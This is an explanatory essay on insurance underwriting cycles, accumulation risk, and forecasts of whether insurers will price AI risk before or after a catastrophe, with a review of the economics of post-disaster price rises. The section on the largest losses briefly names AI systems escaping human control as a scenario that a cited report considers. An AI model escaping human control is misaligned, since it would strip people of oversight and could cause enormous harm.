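# Underwriting cycles and whether AI risk will be priced before or after a catastrophe

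## How insurers set prices and why cover turns cheap or scarce

Insurance is a contract under which a customer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and an insurer pays for certain losses if they happen during a set period, usually a year. The price of business insurance moves in long swings. For some years insurers compete hard, premiums fall and almost any firm can buy cover. Then premiums climb, insurers narrow what they will pay for, and some firms cannot find cover on terms they would accept. The industry calls the cheap period a soft market, the dear one a hard market, and the swing between them the underwriting cycle. (Underwriting is the work of deciding which risks to accept and on what terms.)

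Hard markets, when cover is expensive and scarce, have often followed large losses. It is unclear whether insurers will charge in full for the risk of harm from AI failure or misuse before it causes a large loss or only afterwards. The answer depends partly on how insurers set prices.

### What a premium contains

Most sellers know what a product cost them before they price it. An insurer sells first and learns the cost later, so its price rests on an estimate. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a training text for actuaries (the specialists who estimate insurance costs), start from one identity:

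premium = claims + cost of handling claims + other expenses + underwriting profit

The part of the price that covers claims is the average number of claims per insured unit times the average size of a claim. In one example, two million insured units produce 100,000 claims worth $300 million. That is 0.05 claims per unit at an average of $3,000 each, so the insurer must charge $150 per unit to cover claims alone.

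Insurers collect premiums before they pay claims, sometimes long before, and invest the money in the meantime. They therefore discount future claims. At 5% interest, a $1 million claim due in ten years costs about $614,000 today, while one due in two years costs about $907,000.

Insurers spend a large part of the premium on expenses. In the worked example in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations*, commissions and other costs that rise with the premium take 25 cents of each dollar, fixed costs take 6.5 cents and profit takes 6.1 cents. After a small allowance for customers who pay late, about 61 cents remain for claims.

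The profit figure is a charge for capital, the owners' money that covers the shortfall if claims exceed premiums. Owners want a return for putting that money at risk. The textbook assumes $1 of capital for every $2 of premium, a required return of 12% after tax, and a tax rate of 30%, so the return and the tax on it come to 8.6% of the premium. The capital earns interest worth 2.5% of the premium, which leaves 6.1% for customers to pay. Actuaries call a price built up in this way the technical price.

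Insurers use two ratios to check whether their premiums were high enough. The loss ratio is claims divided by premiums. The combined ratio is claims plus expenses, divided by premiums. When the combined ratio is above 100%, the insurer loses money on underwriting, although investment income may still leave it with an overall profit.

### A thousand firms

Suppose a thousand firms each buy $1 million of cover against a failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year. Expected claims are $10 million a year. This example ignores expenses and discounting, and assumes the insurer wants enough money to survive a 1-in-200 year, meaning one with claims so high that the chance of exceeding them in any year is less than 0.5%. The insurer needs capital to cover the gap between expected claims and claims in that bad year, and the capital costs 10% a year.

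If the failures are independent, as kitchen fires in different cities are, about ten firms fail in a normal year and about 19 in a 1-in-200 year. If one shared cause hits all the firms together, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a thousand claims in the remaining year.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $1,000 million |
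| Capital needed | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.9 million | $99 million |
| Total premium | about $11 million | about $109 million |
| Premium per firm | about $10,900 | about $109,000 |

Expected claims are the same in both columns, but the premiums differ tenfold. The right-hand column shows what insurers call accumulation risk, where one cause produces claims on many policies at once. This is the main reason a risk can be insurable in principle but cost more to insure than most firms will pay.

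A 10% cost of capital is realistic. Carrier Management (2025) reported estimates from the broker Guy Carpenter that put reinsurers' return on equity at 17.6% for 2025 and their average margin over the cost of equity at 8.6 percentage points, which implies a cost of equity of roughly 9% or 10%. If the capital earns 5% while insurers hold it, the premium for the shared-cause case drops to about $60 million, which is still nearly six times the figure for independent failures.

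Examining each firm more closely would not reveal the difference. Actuaries often add a charge that grows with the spread of possible losses. *Risk Loads for Insurers* compares two contractners who each have an expected loss of $1,000, one with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and the other with a rarer but larger accident. Under a rule that adds 0.5% of the standard deviation (a measure of spread) to the expected loss, the first pays $1,050 and the second pays $1,158. The same rule would add about $500 to the premium of each of the thousand firms in either column, because each firm, taken alone, faces the same risk. The missing $98,000 per firm appears only when the insurer considers what the firms have in common.

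Insurers can pass on part of such a risk by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance. A reinsurer has an advantage if its risks are unrelated. Suppose it takes on ten independent risks like the shared cause, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. The chance of two or more losses in one year is about 0.43%, which is less than 1 in 200, so a single fund of $1 billion meets the standard for all ten. Expected claims are $100 million, and the other $900 million of the fund is capital, which costs $90 million. The premium for each risk can therefore be $19 million instead of $109 million. The saving disappears if the ten risks turn out to share a cause. *Actuarial Considerations Regarding Risk and Return* makes the general point that buying reinsurance can lower the premium an insurer needs to charge.

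Investors outside the industry also supply this kind of cover. The best-known instrument is the catastrophe bond, whose buyers earn a high yield but lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

### Short tails, long tails and yearly renewal

Within months of an event, an insurer in a short-tail line such as property knows most of what it will owe. Open Actuarial Textbooks puts full settlement of property claims at two to five years. Claims in long-tail lines take longer. Liability claims that go to court take three to ten years, and workers' compensation, which covers employees injured on the job, can pay one person for forty years or longer.

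A long tail makes a wrong price hard to notice. The insurer must hold a reserve, which is its estimate of what it still owes, including on claims that nobody has reported yet. If the reserve is too small, the shortfall reaches the accounts years after the insurer sold the policy, and by then it may have sold several more years of policies at the same wrong price. Some insurers shorten the tail by selling claims-made policies, which cover only claims made while the policy runs, instead of occurrence policies, which cover harm that happened during the policy year, however late the claim comes. Werner and Modlin note that claims-made cover reduces the pricing risk because the actuary doesn't have to forecast as far ahead.

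Most business policies run for one year. At each renewal the insurer can change the price, alter the terms or withdraw, and the customer can switch to a rival. An insurer therefore has little reason to work out what a risk will cost over a decade. It can adjust last year's price for recent claims, typically those from the past three to seven years.

This method is sensible for car accidents, but it is slow. Feldblum, in *Underwriting Cycles and Business Strategies*, added up the time needed to gather claims, process the data, analyse and file new rates, and then use them for a year. The time between the average past loss and the midpoint of the period when the new rates apply often exceeds three or four years.

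Pricing from past claims also works badly for rare events that hit all customers at once. Actuaries correct for this by removing unusual disasters from the record and adding back a long-run average, which for natural catastrophes usually comes from specialist models. The correction depends on someone being able to estimate that average. If the thousand firms in the earlier example fail independently, five years of records will show about fifty claims, and the insurer can set its price from those. If their failures share one cause, there is a 95% chance that the same five years will show no claims at all. An insurer with no model of the shared cause would then conclude that the firms were very safe customers.

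### One turn of the cycle

The cycle starts because insurers can depart from the technical price. Feldblum wrote that "actuaries indicate rates, but the market sets prices," and described adjustments of up to 50% to the indicated rates for business customers.

In a soft market insurers have had some good years and hold plenty of capital. They compete by cutting premiums, and also by raising limits (the most they will pay), lowering deductibles (the part of a loss that the customer bears) and accepting broader wording. Reported results stay healthy for a while because claims on the cheap policies have yet to arrive. Holzheu and Finucane (2021), in *Understanding the Current Underwriting Cycle*, describe two habits that stretch the phase out. Underwriters judge a price by its change from the previous year, so the market overshoots the cost of claims in both directions, and after a run of good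 years they tend to underestimate losses. (Both men are economists at the reinsurer Swiss Re.)

Eventually claims reduce profits, reserves prove too small, or a disaster depletes capital, and insurers sell less cover. Premiums rise and terms narrow, which is called a hard market. Economists disagree about whether insurers raise prices because they have learned something about the risk or because they have lost money. Either way, high prices then raise profits, which attracts new capital and firms, and competition begins to push prices down again.

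Capacity, the amount of cover that insurers and reinsurers are able and willing to sell, shrinks in a hard market. Holzheu and Finucane distinguish it from capital. An insurer with $990 million of capital that believes firms' failures are independent, and sets aside $9 million for each group of a thousand firms, can cover at least 110 groups. If it then learns that each group has one shared cause of failure, and that the same cause links all the groups, it can cover only one group with the same capital. Its capacity has fallen by more than 99%, although it has lost no money.

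Reinsurance spreads these changes through the market. Insurers renew much of their reinsurance on January 1, and when reinsurers raise prices or offer less, insurers have to hold more capital themselves, pay more to pass the risk on, or sell less cover. They pass the change on to customers through the year. In a soft market, cheap reinsurance lets insurers cut prices further.

The latest cycle followed this pattern. Holzheu and Finucane, writing in August 2021, dated the start of the hardening to 2018. They attributed it mainly to insurers' reduced appetite for risk after rising US court awards, several years of heavy catastrophe losses and great uncertainty about pandemic claims, and they saw no real shortage of capital. The yearly rise in the broker Marsh's quarterly index of global commercial insurance prices reached 22% at the end of 2020 and then shrank. According to Insurance Journal's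 *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4% in Q3, for 5th Quarterly Decline* (2025), the index rose every quarter for seven years before it began to fall in the third quarter of 2024.

Global commercial insurance prices fell 5% in the third quarter of 2026, the ninth quarterly decline in a row, and buyers also got higher limits and lower deductibles (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates fall 6% in Q2 2026* (2026) attributed the previous quarter's fall to surplus capital, cheaper reinsurance and strong competition, and forecast that these conditions would last unless there was a severe storm season or a string of major catastrophes. In the third quarter, property prices fell 10%, while casualty (liability) prices rose 1% because of lawsuits in the United States.

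Reinsurance prices have dropped faster. The usual measure is the rate on line, the premium as a percentage of the cover bought, so $109 million for the thousand firms' $1 billion of cover would be a rate on line of 10.9%. Dyson (2026) reported that three brokers' indices for property-catastrophe reinsurance fell 12% to 15% at the January 2026 renewals because reinsurers offered more cover than insurers wanted. By July, such prices were down about 16% worldwide, according to Guy Carpenter's *July 1, 2026 reinsurance renewals* (2026). Even so, the trade publication Artemis noted after the January renewals that the US index was still around 70% above its 2017 level.

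The cycle does not run on a fixed schedule. *An Insurance Soft Market Landing*, an opinion article in the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, *Actuarial Review*, gives six to eight years as the usual length of a full cycle, yet the last run of price rises alone took seven years. Mildenhall (2018) argues in *Where Is The Insurance Cycle?* that a regular, predictable cycle never existed, only volatility in prices and capacity. He is probably right about the regularity, but the description of soft and hard markets still holds, because it does not depend on predicting when one will give way to the other.

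### Four states of a new risk

A new kind of loss can relate to firms' existing policies in one of four ways. Suppose again that the thousand firms face a new 1% risk of a $1 million loss.

A new risk may be silently covered, meaning that firms hold ordinary liability or property policies that were written before anyone thought of the risk and do not exclude it. The insurer must pay if the loss happens but has charged nothing for covering it. The exposure does not appear in the insurer's books, and the insurer may not know how large it is.

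The insurer may exclude the risk by adding a clause, called an exclusion, that takes the named risk out of the policy. If the wording holds up in court, the insurer's possible loss from that cause falls from $1 billion to nothing on policies sold from then on. Occurrence policies from earlier years do not change.

An exclusion puts no price on the risk. The firms still face $10 million a year in expected losses, which they now bear themselves, but no one has told them the amount. They cannot work it out from a discount either, because an insurer that charged nothing for silent cover has no charge to remove when it withdraws that cover. Careful and careless firms get the same exclusion, whereas insurers could have charged them different premiums. Exclusions also keep insurers from building up the claims record they would normally use to calculate a price, because firms do not file claims for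 losses that are not covered.

Insurers may instead offer affirmative cover, in which the policy names the risk and sets a limit and a premium for it. The premium may be too low. An insurer keen to enter a new market might charge 1,000 firms $5,000 each a year, collecting $5 million against expected claims of $10 million.

Finally, an insurer may cover the risk at a price that pays for expected claims, expenses and the cost of holding capital for a bad year. Before expenses, that price is about $10,900 for each of the thousand firms if their failures are independent, and about $109,000 if they share a cause.

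Outsiders may be unable to tell the last two states apart for a long time. If the firms' losses share a cause and the insurer charges $11,000, it will report a good profit in 99 years out of 100, and rivals who see that profit will be tempted to offer the same cover for less.

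## Three forecasts of when AI risk will be priced

An insurer can charge far too little for a risk and still earn steady profits for years, so people disagree about whether insurers already charge enough for AI risk and what would make them charge more. Some expect insurers to price it properly only after a large loss, while others think they can do so beforehand. A third view is that private insurers will never price the worst losses because they will refuse to cover them.

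Hardly anyone has published a full forecast. The view that AI risk will be priced after a loss comes mostly from underwriters discussing cyber insurance, which covers hacking, data breaches and computer outages. Applying that view to AI in general takes further inference. The other two views come largely from one writer, Cristian Trout, who works in AI insurance.

### After a large loss

In Snape's 2025 trade-press article *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber*, Maria Long, chief underwriting officer at the cyber insurance firm Resilience, took this view. She said premiums were falling because capacity had grown and insurers wanted more market share, while security measures had not kept up with attackers who use AI. Without stricter underwriting and better defences, she said, "those losses will emerge, and the market will harden again."

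The argument for AI in general starts with insurers setting prices from past claims, which can be three or four years out of date. AI agents are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. Three years at that pace is nine doublings, so an insurer using claims that old would be setting prices from the record of agents whose longest tasks were about one five-hundredth as long as today's.

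Much of insurers' AI exposure has no price to correct. Trout and colleagues say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was silent cover, meaning that the policies neither explicitly included nor excluded AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies were still silent and that the market had no clear standard. Insurers may record claims under these policies as ordinary cyber or professional liability claims, in which case nobody learns how much AI-related losses cost.

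Competition makes it hard for a careful insurer to price AI risk before its rivals do. If it charged the thousand firms in the earlier example for a shared cause of failure, a rival could charge them a tenth as much and have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. By then the careful insurer would probably have lost its customers. Surplus capital makes this worse because rivals can afford to keep prices low.

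Several cyber executives think this is already happening in their market. In *Cyber insurers warn AI risks outpacing market pricing*, Adrien Robinson, head of global specialty at the insurer The Hartford, told Snape that rates seemed "a little disconnected" from the risk, and compared the gap to that between climate science and the pricing of natural disasters. Bob Parisi, head of North American cyber solutions at the reinsurer Munich Re, said the market had not yet had its equivalent of Hurricane Katrina, the 2005 storm that insurers use as a benchmark for disaster. He also said that Munich Re does not exclude security breaches caused by AI. Tim Nunziata of the insurer Nationwide said rates had been falling for about three years, though he saw signs that the decline was ending.

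Customers may also wait for a disaster before they buy AI cover. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports this view from Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, who expects a difficult conversation with businesses that recognise the exposure but have limited insurance budgets. Trout and colleagues cite a survey that suggests otherwise, in which over 90% of business leaders wanted cover for generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. However, it is easy to say yes to a survey, and in the example of the thousand firms a shared cause raised the premium tenfold, far more than 10%.

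I discount the executives' complaints somewhat, because underwriters benefit from higher prices. They were also talking about attackers who use AI, which is only one way AI could cause losses. The premises about competition and silent cover do not depend on these complaints.

### Before a large loss

Insurers once found that ordinary policies might require them to pay for cyber losses they had never considered, and they spent years rewriting those policies. In *AI is the next cyber*, Wood describes insurers starting to respond to AI in the same way, with exclusions, tougher questions for customers and the beginnings of a separate market.

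Excluding AI from liability policies could lead insurers to price its risk. A firm that learns its policy no longer covers AI may ask to buy the cover back. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects this "repurchase demand", according to Trout and colleagues. To meet it, an insurer has to write a policy that names AI and set a premium for it. The insurer can use tests in place of the missing claims record, running the customer's system on realistic tasks to see how often it fails and attacking it deliberately to see how badly it can fail.

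Insurers have their own reasons to do this work. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points out that reducing risk lets insurers lower premiums and win customers, and that after selling a policy they gain from every claim they prevent.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviewed how insurers had priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concluded that they do well with risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and badly with risks they have not thought of. Insurers now discuss AI constantly, which would put it among the risks they handle well.

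This argument is weaker than it looks, because whether insurers "recognise" a risk depends on how narrowly one describes it. By Trout's own account, cyber insurers knew about hacking and were still surprised in 2020, when the pandemic sent staff home and attacks surged. An insurer could likewise know that AI systems fail and still not foresee which of its policies will cover the losses.

Trout and colleagues think that AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030, but only if the industry shares records of AI incidents and agrees on safety standards and policy wording. Every insurer would benefit from this work, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it. The report says that good outcomes "are not the default" and blames competition. It also criticises reinsurers for tolerating lax underwriting, and industry bodies for not pushing insurers to end silent cover.

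They hope AI insurance will go better than cyber insurance did, for two reasons. Claims data on AI goes stale within months, so an insurer gives up less by sharing it. And a record of how often a model makes things up is less sensitive than a record of security breaches, which could help attackers. Still, their prediction if nothing changes is close to Long's, so they are advocating early pricing more than predicting it.

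Trout also has a commercial interest. The report discloses that his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance services and maintains one of the safety standards the report compares. The co-authors include staff of insurers, a large broker and AI developers, though they don't necessarily endorse every claim. The warning about failure doesn't go against the company's interest, because the remedy is the kind of service it sells.

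Others in the industry doubt that AI will repeat the cyber experience. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* argues that AI is harder to separate from other risks than cyber was, and that falling liability prices make insurers reluctant to exclude it. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, objects to broad exclusions because they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A specialist named Bretschneider, interviewed for Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, does not expect AI to become a separate line of insurance because it is so close to cyber risk. If she is right, insurers could still price AI early, but inside cyber and liability policies, where outsiders would find the price harder to see.

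### Never, for the worst losses

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for losses below about $50 billion from a single catastrophe, and almost none above that. They put the total US cost of the September 11 attacks at roughly $150 billion and that of the COVID-19 pandemic at about $20 trillion. The AI disasters they consider include AI systems escaping human control and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

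Such losses would be expensive to insure even if they were unlikely. Suppose insurers covered a $50 billion loss with a 1% yearly chance, and capital cost them 10% a year, as in the earlier example. Expected claims would be $500 million a year, but insurers would need another $49.5 billion of capital, which would bring the yearly premium to about $5.5 billion. That is about a third of the roughly $16 billion a year that all cyber insurance sold worldwide brings in.

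A reinsurer can normally reduce this cost by holding many unrelated risks, but a major AI failure could produce claims on cyber, liability and property policies together. It could also hurt the insurers' investments, since a loss of confidence would lower AI companies' share prices. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article about cyber insurance, argues that when losses are this closely linked, insurers either withdraw or charge more than customers can pay, and that governments may have to play a larger role.

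After talking with insurers, Trout thought a few might sell a leading AI developer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expected the market to fail much above $500 million. This is compatible with the $50 billion line, which refers to a single event's losses across the whole economy, but nobody knows how much cover insurers would sell in the wide range between the two figures.

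Demand for insurance is limited too. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against a liability many times its value. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) calls this an extreme case of the "judgment-proof" problem, in which a court could not make anyone pay for the harm. Governments would then step in, because they cannot credibly promise to leave victims without help.

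"Never" refers only to private insurers, however. In the same paper, written before he joined the industry, Trout proposed that AI developers pay the government a compulsory fee each time they train a large model. The fee would depend on regular surveys of experts about the chance of disaster. To encourage honesty, a scoring method would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. The state would then be pricing the worst AI risks before a catastrophe, whereas nobody would have priced them if it simply paid for the damage afterwards.

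The boundary between the losses insurers cover and those left to the state could also move. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could insure one another through a jointly owned company, and that catastrophe bonds could bring in outside investors, though such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. The forecast that insurers will never price the largest losses is compatible with either of the other two, because insurers might price everyday AI failures early or late and still leave the largest losses to the state.

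### Where the forecasts part

The most basic disagreement is among economists, over whether new information or lost capital makes insurers raise prices. If new information does, a near miss or a bad test result could be enough, whereas if lost capital does, warnings will have little effect until insurers have lost money. Interpretations of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, differ widely. Cyber executives describe it as a near miss that the market has not yet learned from. Trout put the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion and took the lack of large premium increases as a sign that insurers had already allowed for such events.

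People also disagree about how quickly AI claims will surface. Lawsuits can take years, and Trout and colleagues note that a failing agent often appears to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong answers. Insurers could therefore sell underpriced policies for several years before the claims arrive. But Trout and colleagues also argue that developers replace AI systems so often that a hidden defect has less time to do damage than, say, a toxic chemical. Fast claims would help insurers price everyday errors before a catastrophe. They would help much less with failures that share a cause, because the first claims from those may arrive by the thousands.

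Whether an exclusion counts as pricing is partly a matter of definition. Garlick (2026) reports in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* that after Anthropic, an AI developer, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, insurers first changed policy wording and exclusions, not prices. Trout and colleagues call exclusions a healthy correction, but also a "market exit" with no clear way back. If insurers excluded AI everywhere and a disaster followed, they would have avoided the loss without ever pricing the risk.

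In *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026), Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says that the standard tests of AI models show what a model can do under controlled conditions. Insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems would fail together. Trout and colleagues agree that standard tests are too crude to price a particular system, and want tests designed around each customer's use. The open question is whether any test of one system can reveal failures that many systems share. Trout also reports that the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to struggle to tell safer AI companies from riskier ones and to fall back on rough measures such as size and sector.

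Finally, reinsurers may know more than everyone else because they see the policies of many insurers. They could notice a build-up of AI risk early and restrict cover before a loss. But according to Pocock, without independent access to the most capable models, reinsurers and insurers may charge extra for uncertainty instead of for the actual risk. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on the same few AI providers. Reinsurers therefore cannot use that figure to decide when to restrict cover.

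### Results that would count for each forecast

To judge the forecasts, we need to define a large loss and a price. Trout and colleagues call events "catastrophic" if they cost roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is a reasonable threshold if the claims come from one AI cause. A strict definition of a price would require that the policy name AI and that the premium be lower for safer systems and include a charge for failures that many customers share.

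| Forecast | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| After a large loss | AI cover stays silent or cheap through several near misses. After a large insured loss, prices jump and terms narrow, even for firms that made no claim. | Before any large loss, insurers raise AI premiums and charge riskier systems much more. |
| Before a large loss | Most AI exposure moves into policies that name it. Premiums vary with test results and with reliance on a shared provider. The first large loss then changes prices little. | Exclusions spread but few firms buy the cover back, or tested and untested systems pay the same price. |
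| Never, for the worst losses | Years after a large loss, with prices high and new capital arriving, private insurers still offer no cover above $50 billion for one AI cause. Governments carry the risk. | Insurers or bond investors commit tens of billions of dollars to named AI risks at a stated price. |

The present lack of cover above $50 billion does little to distinguish the three forecasts, because people who hold any of them would expect it today. A jump in prices after a loss would be stronger evidence for the after-a-loss forecast if insurers had been selling AI cover at low prices than if they had excluded AI risk.

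Silent cover is a practical obstacle because outsiders cannot compare prices that policies don't state. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report their AI policies, premiums and claims separately, as US regulators already do for cyber insurance. Until that happens, much of the evidence will come from brokers and insurers, who have an interest in what the market believes.

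## Whether prices jump after a disaster because of new information or lost capital

Insurance usually costs more after a disaster, either because insurers have learned that the risk is larger than they thought or because they have paid out so much that they can sell less cover than before. The higher price is evidence about the risk if insurers have learned something, but if they have only lost capital, it reflects their finances and should fall again once they recover.

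Economists start from what Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, call the perfect markets model. In this model, the premium equals expected claims, expenses and taxes, discounted to the day of sale, and insurers can raise as much capital as they need at a fair cost. A disaster therefore raises premiums only if it leads insurers to expect higher claims. A fall in interest rates also raises premiums, because insurers earn less on the money they hold until they pay claims. The rival theories of the underwriting cycle each drop one or more of these assumptions.

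### Late information

The oldest theories attribute underwriting cycles to slow data. In 1985 the economist Emilio Venezian argued that insurers extrapolate from past claims, so they react late to changes and often too strongly. Two years later Cummins and Outreville replied that profits could swing even if insurers forecast as well as their data allowed, because of two delays. Insurers set next year's prices before this year's claims data are ready, and a calendar year's accounts mix policies from two pricing periods.

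Suppose claims rise unexpectedly by $100 million a year and stay there, and that the accounts draw equally on both pricing periods. Reported profit is $50 million lower than it would have been in the first year, $100 million lower in the second and $50 million lower in the third. Prices have caught up by the fourth year, so a single surprise makes reported profit fall and then recover over several years.

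Leng and Venezian (2003), in *Underwriting Profits*, tested this theory. If no surprise affects profits for more than three years, profits three or more years apart should be unrelated. They found that such profits were related in data from the United States, Europe and Asia covering various periods between 1955 and 1997. The theory also implies cycles of six to eight years, but 10 of the 19 cycles they collected from published studies fell outside that range. Venezian had his own rival explanation, but the prediction he tested follows directly from Cummins and Outreville's equation.

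If slow data cause the cycle, a price rise after a loss reflects old information. Prices might also overshoot if Venezian was right about how insurers react.

### Lost capital, step by step

The main alternative is the capacity-constraint theory, which Gron (1994, *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*) and Winter (1994, *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*) developed separately. Cummins and Danzon (1997, *Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets*) explain its reasoning and then criticise it.

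Customers or regulators insist that an insurer's chance of failing be close to zero, so its capital limits how much cover it can sell.

Capital is expensive for insurers to hold, partly because of taxes. New capital costs more than retained profits because issuing shares is costly and outside investors know less about an insurer's condition than its managers do. An insurer therefore does not replace lost capital at once. It also does not return excess capital to shareholders, because it might later have to pay to raise the money again.

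In the earlier example, each group of a thousand firms with independent failures needs $9 million of capital, and each firm pays about $10,900 a year. If insurers hold $990 million of capital, they can cover 110 groups. If an earthquake then costs them $330 million on their property policies, the remaining $660 million supports only 73 groups, and about 37,000 firms must go without cover. Each firm's chance of failure is still 1% a year, but the firms now compete for a limited supply of cover.

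If the price has to reach $15,000 before enough firms give up insurance, insurers earn about $300 million more than usual on the 73,000 firms they still cover. That nearly replaces the money lost in the earthquake. Within a year or two there is enough capital to cover all 110 groups, and competition pushes the price back towards $10,900.

The same reasoning explains soft markets, when insurers with spare capital compete for business. The theory therefore implies that the gap between premiums and expected claims widens when capital is scarce and narrows when it is plentiful. The perfect markets model does not predict this pattern.

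### Weak insurers and price wars

Cummins and Danzon doubted that customers treat every insurer as safe. A policy is a promise to pay later, much like a bond from a company that might go bankrupt. An insurer is less likely to keep that promise after a large loss, so customers who notice will pay it less. In their model, a loss can lower an insurer's price as well as raise it.

Cummins and Danzon studied US insurers from 1980 to 1988, measuring price as premiums, net of expenses, divided by the discounted value of claims. Safer insurers charged more, and prices by this measure fell in response to the heavy losses of the mid-1980s. Liability premiums rose sharply in those years, but Cummins and Danzon attribute most of the increase to higher expected claims, changes in interest rates and the return of the usual margin after a period of price-cutting.

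They also found that insurers raised record amounts of new capital in 1985 and 1986, which fits poorly with a theory in which new capital is hard to get. That capital may still have been expensive. When investors put money into a damaged insurer, holders of old policies become more likely to be paid in full but pay nothing extra, so part of the investors' money in effect goes to them.

Harrington and Danzon asked why prices fall too low before a loss. One possibility is that insurers without a valuable reputation or loyal customers have little to lose, so they can sell cheap policies and keep the profit if claims turn out low. If claims are high and such an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay many of the claims, so its customers have little reason to avoid it. Stronger rivals then cut their own prices for a while to keep customers they spent money attracting.

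The other possibility is the winner's curse. If ten insurers estimate the cost of covering a firm and the lowest bid wins, the winner is likely to be the one that underestimated most. Inexperienced insurers may not allow for this.

Harrington and Danzon used general liability insurers' results from 1980 to 1982 to test whether underpricing came from recklessness or honest mistakes. An insurer that underprices should grow quickly and later have to raise its early estimates of claims. Both happened more at insurers that passed a large share of their liabilities to reinsurers, which can hide underpricing from regulators, and less at mutual insurers, which belong to their customers. Inexperience, which could lead to honest mistakes, did not generally predict both outcomes. The evidence therefore favours recklessness. However, if rivals matched the lowest prices, differences between insurers would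 have shrunk, and the test could have missed some mistakes. Estimates also proved too low across the industry, so recklessness was not the only problem.

The theories differ most clearly in what should happen to cover that has nothing to do with the disaster.

| Reason for the price rise after an earthquake | Price of hurricane cover | When the rise ends |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers learned about earthquakes, promptly or late | No change | When they revise the estimate again |
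| Insurers lost capital | Rises too | When they rebuild their capital |
| Customers worry that insurers may fail | Falls at weakened insurers | When those insurers recover |
| A price war ended | Rises if it was below cost | When price-cutting resumes |

### A test on 489 reinsurance contracts

Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, used this difference to separate the effect of new information from that of lost capital. They obtained 489 contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter had arranged for 37 US insurers between 1970 and 1994. Under a typical contract, a reinsurer might pay up to $100 million of an insurer's losses above $200 million from a single catastrophe.

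US catastrophe losses from 1992 to 1994 provided plenty of new information. They came to $38.6 billion in 1994 dollars, more than the total for the previous 43 years. The average price in 1993 was five to seven times its historical average.

To compare contracts, Froot and O'Connell defined the price as the premium divided by the expected claims, and the quantity of reinsurance as the expected claims. They used records from 1949 to 1994 to estimate how often each kind of catastrophe struck each region and how large the losses were. They then simulated 1,250 years of disasters and calculated what each contract would have paid, given the insurer's share of the market in each region.

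Prices generally rose when quantities fell, which is consistent with a shrinking supply, but a change in beliefs about risk could produce the same pattern because the estimate of expected claims was fixed. Suppose a hurricane convinced everyone that hurricanes cost twice as much as they had believed. A fair premium would double while the estimate in the denominator stayed the same, so the measured price would appear to double even though nobody was paying more for the same risk. The measured quantity could also fall, because an insurer wanting the same real protection as before would now buy a contract that looked smaller under the old estimate.

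Froot and O'Connell therefore compared contracts with different exposures. A hurricane in Florida may teach reinsurers about hurricanes, but it says little about Californian earthquakes. If new information drives prices, they should rise mainly on contracts exposed to hurricanes. If lost capital does, they should rise on all contracts, because the same capital backs them all. In simplified form, their equation was:

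change in price = a + b × recent losses + c × (recent losses × the contract's exposure to that kind of loss)

A positive b points to lost capital and a positive c to new information. A matching equation used the change in quantity.

The first measure of exposure was regional. A $10 billion catastrophe raised the price of all contracts by about 19% on average over the following year. An insurer with all of its market share in the affected region paid only about 4% more than an insurer with none. The quantity of reinsurance bought fell by about 5%.

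Measuring exposure by type of catastrophe is a better test, because reinsurers can learn about hurricanes in one region from a hurricane in another. By this measure, a $10 billion catastrophe raised prices by over 40% and cut the quantity of reinsurance by 8% to 16%. Prices did not rise more for contracts more exposed to the type of disaster that had just happened.

Hurricane Andrew, which caused about $20 billion of losses in August 1992, allows a more direct comparison. Reinsurance prices rose sharply even for insurers with no business in the Southeast, where Andrew struck. They rose most for the insurers with the least exposure to hurricanes in any region.

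Jeremy Stein, an economist who commented on the study, thought the Andrew comparison was perhaps its best evidence. He was less sure of the equations' exact figures, because Froot and O'Connell had to estimate each contract's exposure. Two insurers with equal shares of the Californian market can face very different earthquake losses if one insures more buildings near a fault. Errors in these estimates make exposure look less important and the general price rise more important, so they exaggerate the role of capital. Stein said he would be very surprised if these errors explained the whole result.

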